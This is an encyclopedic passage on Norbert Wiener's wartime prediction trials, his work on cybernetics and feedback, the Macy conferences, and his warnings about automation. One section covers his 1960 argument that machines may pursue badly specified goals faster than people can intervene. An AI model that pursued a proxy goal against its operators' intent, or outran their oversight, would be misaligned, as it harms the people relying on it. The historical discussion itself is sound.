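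For his report of 1 December 1942, Wiener calculated weights from flight 303 and used the last 10 seconds of data to predict the plane's position 20 seconds ahead. A plane's position does not vary around a fixed average, so he worked with the changes in position from one second to the next. The spectrum of these changes had a marked dip at a period of about 13.5 seconds. He attributed variations slower than this to the plane's motion and faster ones mostly to tracking errors.

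On flight 303 the statistical prediction was closer than a ten-second memory point in 90 cases out of 134, and it reduced the mean square error, but it scored only 43 hits to the memory point's 41. When Wiener applied the weights from flight 303 to flight 304, the mean square error still fell slightly, but the memory point scored 53 hits to the prediction's 48. This was the more important test, because a gunner would have to use weights from past flights on a new one. Wiener fixed the weights beforehand in these trials, whereas Galison describes a predictor that started each attack with no data and learned the habits of the particular pilot.

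The two flights also exposed the weakness of Wiener's measure of error. A few very bad predictions early in flight 303 dominated the mean square error, so the method gave most weight to reducing errors on shots that would have missed anyway.

On 15 January 1943 Wiener reported a new set of trials with a different procedure, so the hits are not comparable with December's. He now started with the memory-point method, using the first recorded position as a fixed memory point, and applied statistics only to its sideways errors. He combined data from both flights and dropped the ten-second limit on the past. Over about 165 seconds of each flight, again counting any burst within 40 yards as a hit, the results were:

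| Method | Hits on flight 303 | Hits on flight 304 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed memory point | 6 | 35 |
| Memory point ten seconds back | 22 | 55 |
| Fixed memory point with statistical correction | 23 | 49 |

The statistical correction greatly improved the fixed memory point, especially on flight 303, which curved visibly. But simply moving the memory point along behind the plane did as well, with 77 hits in total against 72. Wiener found it easy to devise statistical methods that did slightly better on either flight alone, but not on both, probably because they fitted the peculiarities of a single flight.

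He gave three possible reasons for the failure: poor tracking, the ten-second limit, and the plane's freedom to change course while the shell was in the air. In December he was already convinced that the last mattered most. The January trials support this view, since his method still showed no clear advantage without the ten-second limit. He thought it would almost certainly have done better over shorter times, but at short range gunners used light, rapid-firing weapons and could correct their aim by watching their tracer shells.

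Later events fit this explanation. In the summer of 1944, guns with Bell Laboratories' M-9 predictor defended England against the V-1 flying bomb. The M-9 worked best against targets flying straight and level, as the V-1 did because it had no pilot. The guns also had a new radar and shells that exploded near a target. Mindell credits the guns with destroying 1,286 V-1s between 17 July and 31 August.

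Wiener reported a negative result, writing that long-range prediction had reached the point of diminishing returns and that the services should concentrate on making predictors quickly and keeping them simple to use. But two similar flights were too few to design a predictor from, and both records were based on the false assumption that the plane's height was constant. He called for tests on tens and probably hundreds of flights as part of a long-term programme, since he expected no great improvement in time for the war. Bigelow had already concluded by November that the method had no practical use in gun control at that time. The NDRC ended the project in January 1943, after spending just over $30,000 on it and the theoretical report.

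### Who did what first

Wiener acknowledged in December 1942 that Andrei Kolmogorov had worked out essentially the same theory of prediction somewhat earlier. He wrote that he had not known of Kolmogorov's work until his own report was well under way. Kolmogorov therefore has priority for the basic theory. He had treated sequences of separate values, while Wiener also dealt with continuous signals, the removal of noise and the design of circuits to apply the theory.

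Engineers found these additions very useful after the war. Weaver, who had doubted the predictor, told his NDRC colleagues in 1944 that the theory of smoothing data would be one of their group's outstanding contributions. The report, which Wiener refused to supply to a missile researcher in 1947, came out as a book in 1949. History of Information's *Norbert Weiner Formulates Communication Theory as a Statistical Problem* quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, as saying that the report contained "the first clear-cut formulation of communication theory as a statistical problem".

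In his memoir *I Am a Mathematician*, Wiener describes his wartime work as an extension of his harmonic analysis and his theory of Brownian motion, which is fair. He also takes credit for "transferring the whole theory of the servomechanism bodily to communication engineering", but Mindell argues that engineers were already joining the two subjects. When Wiener proposed in 1940 to apply circuit theory to servomechanisms, he was setting out, without knowing it, to repeat work that Bode published that year.

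Wiener was also not the first to treat a person as part of a control system. In May 1941 the MIT engineer Harold Hazen urged Weaver to have the human operator studied as a servomechanism. A year later E. B. Ferrell of Bell Laboratories analysed a gunner's eye, brain and muscles as parts of a feedback loop. Secrecy might excuse Wiener for not citing such memoranda, but he also rarely cited published work on feedback by Bode, Hazen and others.

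Wiener's own report supports Mindell. In it he recalled that in 1940 he had been very interested in applying communication methods to servomechanisms, and added that this had since become "a routine matter". If the idea had been his alone, it would have had only two years to become routine across the field, and the NDRC had circulated his main report only that February. The memoir's claim is therefore too strong. His distinctive contribution was to treat both prediction and communication as problems about the statistics of time series.

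### Purpose and feedback

The predictor also led Wiener into philosophy. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the unsuccessful project set him thinking about purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the present state and an intended one. He developed the idea with Bigelow and Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist at Harvard Medical School.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) set out to describe animals and machines in the same terms, by their inputs and outputs. They called behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. This definition includes a torpedo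 that seeks its target, but excludes a clock, whose orderly motion leads to no particular final condition, and a roulette wheel, which is designed to have no purpose.

Purposeful behaviour often works through feedback, using the measured result of one action to correct the next. Suppose a gun points 8 degrees to one side of its target. If each correction removes half the remaining error, the error falls to 4, 2 and then 1. If each correction is 2.5 times the error, the first subtracts 20 and leaves an error of −12. The next errors are 18 and −27, so the gun swings from side to side, further each time. In general, a correction of c times the error multiplies the error by 1 − c, and the error shrinks only if c is between 0 and 2. Delay can also cause these swings, because a late correction may push the gun further in the direction it is already moving.

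Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. Such patients may show no obvious disorder at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Physiologists could test this idea, but many different faults can make a system oscillate, so the resemblance alone could not show which one the patients had.

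Some purposeful acts are too quick to correct once they have begun. A snake may strike at a frog so fast that signals from its eyes cannot reach its muscles in time to adjust the strike. The snake still needs to see the frog first, so "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" could hold that all purposeful behaviour requires some signal from the goal, even though some of it occurs without continuous feedback.

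The paper then ranked purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it requires. An amoeba only moves towards the source of a stimulus. A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target must predict the paths of both the target and the stone, as an anti-aircraft gunner must with a plane and a shell.

"Teleology" in the title means explanation by goals. Scientists distrusted it because it seemed to make a future event the cause of an earlier one. With feedback, the current error determines the next correction, so the cause comes before the effect.

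The American philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the definition was far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) pointed out that even "behaviour" covered too much, since a still object would count as behaving if things moved around it. Galison recounts Taylor's other examples of things the definition would count as purposeful: a clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve, a brick that falls from a building and kills a passer-by, and a roulette wheel, the original paper's model of purposelessness, with a lead weight added to its rim.

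Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue with *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything they had written. According to Galison, they accepted that the weighted wheel was purposeful but called it passive, unlike a guided missile or a predictor, which is active. This changed their position, because in 1943 they had treated only active behaviour as purposeful.

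The distinction between active and passive behaviour also excludes the brick, which gets its energy from its fall, but not the clock, which runs on stored energy and so is active by the 1943 definition. Limiting purpose to behaviour that feedback corrects would have excluded the clock, because nothing in its mechanism responds to how far away midnight is. This narrower definition would have met Taylor's examples better, but it would also have excluded the striking snake.

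## Cybernetics, the Macy conferences and public warnings, 1943 to 1964

After the NDRC ended the predictor project, Wiener kept the project's idea that nerves and machines use feedback in the same way. His main partner was still Rosenblueth, a colleague of the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon. Cannon had introduced the term homeostasis for the way the body keeps its internal conditions steady. For example, getting too hot makes people sweat and getting too cold makes them shiver, which brings their temperature back toward normal. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a house in the same way. Segal counts homeostasis among the pillars of cybernetics, and adds that Leo Wiener, a friend of Cannon's, had taken Norbert to see Cannon's laboratory.

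The 1943 paper had compared overcorrecting machines with patients whose hands swing. Wiener (1948) recalled in *Cybernetics* that he and Bigelow knew a ship's steering engine could overcorrect in this way, and they asked Rosenblueth whether any illness did the same to people. Rosenblueth immediately named the patients' disorder, purpose tremor. Wiener called the tremor a significant confirmation. It is stronger evidence than a likeness noticed afterwards, because he and Bigelow asked about such a disorder before they knew it existed. Too little feedback also causes trouble. In tabes dorsalis, a form of syphilis, the spinal nerves stop carrying the sense of where the limbs are. The muscles still work, but patients cannot pick up a pencil unless they watch their hands.

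### Messages and information

Wiener and Bigelow concluded that control and communication were one problem. A gun turning towards its target and a hand reaching for a pencil both need a signal that shows how far off they still are. Wiener called any such signal a message and treated it as a time series. The same mathematics would apply whether the message travelled by wire, lever or nerve.

He also wanted to measure how much information a message conveys. If a quantity is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a reading narrows it to an interval of length L, the information gained is −log₂ L. Halving the range gives 1 unit, now called a bit, and narrowing it to an eighth gives 3.

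This measure of information can be applied to Wiener's wartime theory of filtering. In the earlier example, the signal had variance 4, and the best estimate from one noisy reading left an error variance of 0.8. If signal and noise both follow normal distributions, the reading conveys ½ log₂(4/0.8), or about 1.16 bits. A less noisy reading would leave less error and convey more information.

Claude Shannon, by then at Bell Laboratories, published essentially the same measure of information as Wiener in 1948, but with the opposite sign. Shannon measured the uncertainty before a message arrives, which he called entropy, while Wiener thought of information as the order gained, and so as negative entropy.

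Wiener and Shannon used the measure of information differently. Wiener asked how well a receiver could recover a signal that noise had already spoiled, whereas Shannon let the sender encode the message before transmitting it. If noise flips one digit in ten, sending each digit three times and taking the majority reduces errors to 2.8%, but cuts the speed to a third. Shannon proved that better codes can make errors as rare as desired at any speed below a limit set by the channel. Segal describes Wiener's ideas as concerning information in the broadest context, and says the work of Shannon's school probably provided the main evidence of their practical relevance.

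### The book of 1948

Wiener took the name cybernetics from the Greek word for a steersman. Nemenyi (2019), in *What is an internet?*, notes that Wiener shared the credit for the name with Rosenblueth in 1948 but later claimed it for himself, though he acknowledged that the French physicist André-Marie Ampère had used the word in another sense a century before. The mathematician John von Neumann, whose interests overlapped with Wiener's more than anyone else's did, wrote in his review, *Cybernetics or control and communication in the animal and the machine* (1949), that the word "may not be illuminating" but that the rest of the book's title gave technically prepared readers the lead they needed.

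*Cybernetics* argues that any living thing or machine that pursues a goal must take in information about the results of its actions and respond to it. Engineers, physiologists and statisticians had therefore been studying the same processes under different names and repeating one another's work. Wiener wanted teams of specialists who understood their neighbours' fields, since ten physiologists who know no mathematics get no further with a mathematical problem than one does. The chapters cover time series, feedback, computers and the nervous system, the recognition of shapes, mental illness and society.

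Wiener compared computers with brains because both seemed to work by switching. A nerve cell either fires or does not, and an electronic tube in a digital computer is either on or off. In 1940 he had sent Vannevar Bush a proposal for a computer that would work with digits instead of measured quantities, use electronic tubes and binary arithmetic, run without human intervention and store its own data. The proposal did not get enough priority for work to begin immediately. All these features later became standard, but Wiener wrote that they were in the spirit of the time and did not claim sole credit, a more modest position than the one he took on servomechanisms in his memoir.

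The first edition was full of misprints, and most readers probably could not follow the mathematics, but it became a best-seller. About three years later, Time's *Come the Revolution* called the book a classic and Wiener a prophet whom hardheaded businessmen listened to.

Segal thought cybernetics contributed a broad, coherent outlook and a useful guide to experiment, "rather than any difficult or incisive technical accomplishment". Wiener's earlier mathematics had worked well for circuits whose behaviour does not change from day to day. Living things and societies are more complicated and less regular, so a general theory explains much less about them. Segal's assessment seems right about the 1948 book. In the preface to the 1961 edition, Wiener worried that the book's once shocking ideas might now look trite.

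By then he had a more definite result, on nonlinear devices, which he set out in *Nonlinear Problems in Random Theory* (1958). Segal considers the book probably his most important later work. A linear circuit responds to two signals together with the sum of its responses to each, so engineers can test it with pure tones. This is not true of an amplifier that distorts. Wiener proposed feeding the same random noise into the unknown device (the "black box") and a set of known circuits ("white boxes") designed to have uncorrelated outputs.

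Suppose the black box's output is y = 3a + 2b, where a and b are the outputs of two white boxes, each with an average square of 1, and the average of ab is 0. Then the average of ya is 3 and the average of yb is 2. Combining the white boxes' outputs in these proportions produces a system that behaves like the black box, even if its internal structure is completely different.

### The Macy conferences

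Wiener tried out his ideas on other fields at the Macy conferences, ten meetings that the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation sponsored between March 1946 and April 1953. All were in New York except the last, which was in Princeton. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired them. In 1943 he and the young logician Walter Pitts had shown how networks of simplified nerve cells could carry out logical operations. Other regulars included von Neumann, Rosenblueth, Bigelow, the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead, and the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie. Nobody published proceedings of the first five meetings, so the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* draws on later histories by Steve Heims and Jean-Pierre Dupuy.

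At the first meeting, von Neumann described digital computers and Wiener described self-regulating machines. Both claimed that their theories would be useful in economics and political science, although no economist or political scientist attended any of the ten conferences. In 1948 Wiener spoke on order and chaos. The following year Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian newcomer, suggested renaming the conferences "Cybernetics", and the others agreed enthusiastically. According to von Foerster, Wiener left the room to hide his tears.

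The members argued for years about whether the brain is digital, as in McCulloch and Pitts's networks, or analog, with quantities that vary continuously. The physiologist Ralph Gerard argued for analog in 1946 and again in 1950, when he also complained of inflated claims and too much publicity. Pitts repeatedly attacked Kubie's psychoanalysis as unscientific. In 1949 von Neumann sent a message that the brain had too few nerve cells to account for human abilities, and the group debated it until Pitts showed that von Neumann's calculation was invalid. The biologist Max Delbrück attended one meeting, in 1948, and in the 1960s called it "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane".

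Some social scientists hoped for more from cybernetics than Wiener thought it could give. Triclot (2006), in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, points out that most of the book's chapter on society compares societies with information-processing machines, but that near the end Wiener denies that mathematics can do much for social science. He argued that social scientists cannot separate themselves from what they observe, and that their statistics do not cover long enough periods. This was a retreat from his claims in 1946, but it was consistent with his wartime experience. Two similar flights had given him too little data to design a predictor, and social scientists have only one history of each country to work from, under conditions that keep changing.

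Wiener did not attend the eighth conference, in March 1951, or any later one. Around the end of that year he broke off relations with McCulloch, Pitts and their circle. The quarrel seems to have come too late to explain his absence in March, and the evidence doesn't settle what caused it. In a 2005 biography, Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman blame Wiener's wife, Margaret, for falsely telling him that young men in the circle had seduced one of the Wieners' daughters. Their account rests heavily on what Jerome Lettvin, a member of the circle, recalled decades later about a conversation he had not heard. Others put more weight on professional grievances. The break cut Wiener off from some of the people best placed to develop his ideas about the brain, just before McCulloch moved to MIT.

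### Refusing military work

Wiener took his first public stand before *Cybernetics* appeared. An engineer at Boeing who was working on guided missiles asked him for a copy of his wartime report, and the Atlantic Monthly printed Wiener's refusal in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He admitted that he could protest only as a matter of form, because the engineer could request the report from the government, which owned it. But he argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, giving out scientific information was not necessarily innocent. In his view, the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted with it, and guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, without protecting civilians at home. He did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

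Wiener was wrong about the missiles, since by 1954 the US Army was deploying some to shoot down bombers, the task he had worked on himself. His refusal also withheld very little, because the report came out as a book two years later. Triclot regards Wiener's opposition to the arms race as fairly typical of the atomic scientists' movement, but thinks his objection to military science changed his research. He turned away from computer science, which depended heavily on military money, and towards work such as prostheses for disabled people.

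### Automation

Wiener was much more alone on automation. He felt responsible for machines that his work had helped make possible, and at first he considered keeping his ideas to himself. He later decided, in words quoted by IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), to move from "the greatest secrecy to a position of the greatest publicity".

In 1949 a leading industrial corporation asked Wiener whether it should start making servomechanisms. He refused to advise it and wrote instead to Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, Wiener (1949) said he would have advised the company to build a small, cheap, fast computer, connect it to photocells and thermometers, have it move shafts and other machinery, and feed their positions back into it. A new program would adapt it to a new job. He wrote that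 this would lead to car assembly lines without workers, and guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war took workers into the armed services.

Wiener thought refusing was not enough, because other people would soon have the same idea. He saw two options for the union: it could help produce the machines and use the profits for its members, or it could try to suppress the machines. He offered to support either policy without pay. According to Triclot, Wiener and Reuther corresponded for several years and considered a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists, which was never formed.

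Wiener's design for an automatic factory was a good forecast of how computers would control factories, but his timetable was much too short. The Korean War began in 1950 without producing mass unemployment. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist who had worked at IBM, noted in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) that the factory Wiener imagined had still not been fully realised three decades later.

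In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), written for general readers, Wiener expected demand for purely repetitive factory work to end abruptly and for good. He thought farm workers were better protected because the ground, crops and weather vary. He did not want to save repetitive jobs for their own sake, since he thought they degraded people by using so little of their ability. He worried about the workers, who would have to compete with machines on the terms of slave labour. He could also be optimistic, writing in a 1952 paper quoted by Samuel that the age of the machine might bring a great flourishing of prosperity and culture, provided people came before their means of production.

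### Machines that take orders literally

Wiener also worried about machines that did exactly what people told them. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* describes an essay he drafted for The New York Times in 1949, which the paper did not print. In it he predicted that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask". He developed the idea in a December 1959 lecture, which Science published the following May.

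In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and so can always be kept under control. His main counterexample was Samuel's checkers program, which scored each possible move by adding up weighted features, such as pieces gained and mobility, and chose the move with the highest total. For example, with weights of 3 for pieces and 1 for mobility, a capture that gains one piece but loses two units of mobility scores 3 − 2 = 1, so the program chooses it over a quiet move that scores 0.

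The programmer chose the features, and at intervals the program reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit the difference between wins and losses. If the weight on mobility rises to 2, the same capture scores −1 and the program does not make it. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this the program could beat the man who wrote it.

People might understand everything a very fast machine did, but too late to intervene. Wiener treated human control as a feedback process, which needs timely information as well as an off switch. He compared the machine's operator to a patient who is strong enough to stand but falls because the brain receives no information about the body's position.

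Such a delay does most harm when the machine has the wrong goal. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He also cited W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener argued that a machine controlling nuclear weapons would have to train on war games, because too few people would survive real wars for it to learn from them. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. He concluded that people had to be sure, before starting a machine they could not stop in time, that its purpose was the one they really wanted, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

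Wiener had met a harmless version of this problem. On flight 304, his prediction method reduced the mean square error, as he had designed it to do, but scored fewer hits than the memory-point method. He could compare the results on paper before anyone built a predictor. His 1960 warning concerns cases where people discover that a goal was badly chosen only when it causes damage.

Samuel replied in Science that September. In extracts quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie", has no will and, apart from rare malfunctions, produces only what someone has put into it. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules.

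Samuel's objection doesn't answer Wiener's main argument, which does not require machines to have a will. The bottle factory carries out its owner's instructions perfectly, and the harm comes from the subsidiary steps that Samuel allowed for. His point about responsibility was stronger, because somebody must have chosen the bad goal. Wiener had invited the objection by comparing machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters.

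Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in 1981 he called Wiener's later fears an "almost paranoid obsession" and largely unjustified. That judgment was fair for the computers of 1981, but Wiener was warning about machines that would keep improving, and he gave no date for the danger. Wiener did repeat a forecast from friends that a machine would play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, and a computer first earned a master's rating in 1983.

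Wiener's last book on these questions, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), grew out of lectures he gave in 1962. It covers machines that learn, machines that reproduce themselves and the division of work between machines and people, and compares them with religious ideas about a creator and its creatures. The golem of the title is a clay figure that comes to life in Jewish legend. In a passage that The Marginalian (2019) reprints, Wiener wrote that the future would be a struggle against the limits of human intelligence, "not a comfortable hammock" with robot slaves in attendance. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report early in 1964, he said that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". This put the blame on people, a position closer to Samuel's than their exchange suggests.

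### Honours and death

Wiener distrusted official honours. He resigned from the National Academy of Sciences in 1941, eight years after his election, because he disliked its exclusiveness and official power. He hesitated over the 1963 National Medal of Science but accepted it, and President Lyndon Johnson presented it to him in January 1964. The citation praised his "marvellously versatile contributions" to mathematics, engineering and biology. Two months later Wiener was on a lecture tour of Scandinavia with his wife when, according to Segal, he collapsed in a speech laboratory. He died in Stockholm on 18 March 1964, aged 69.
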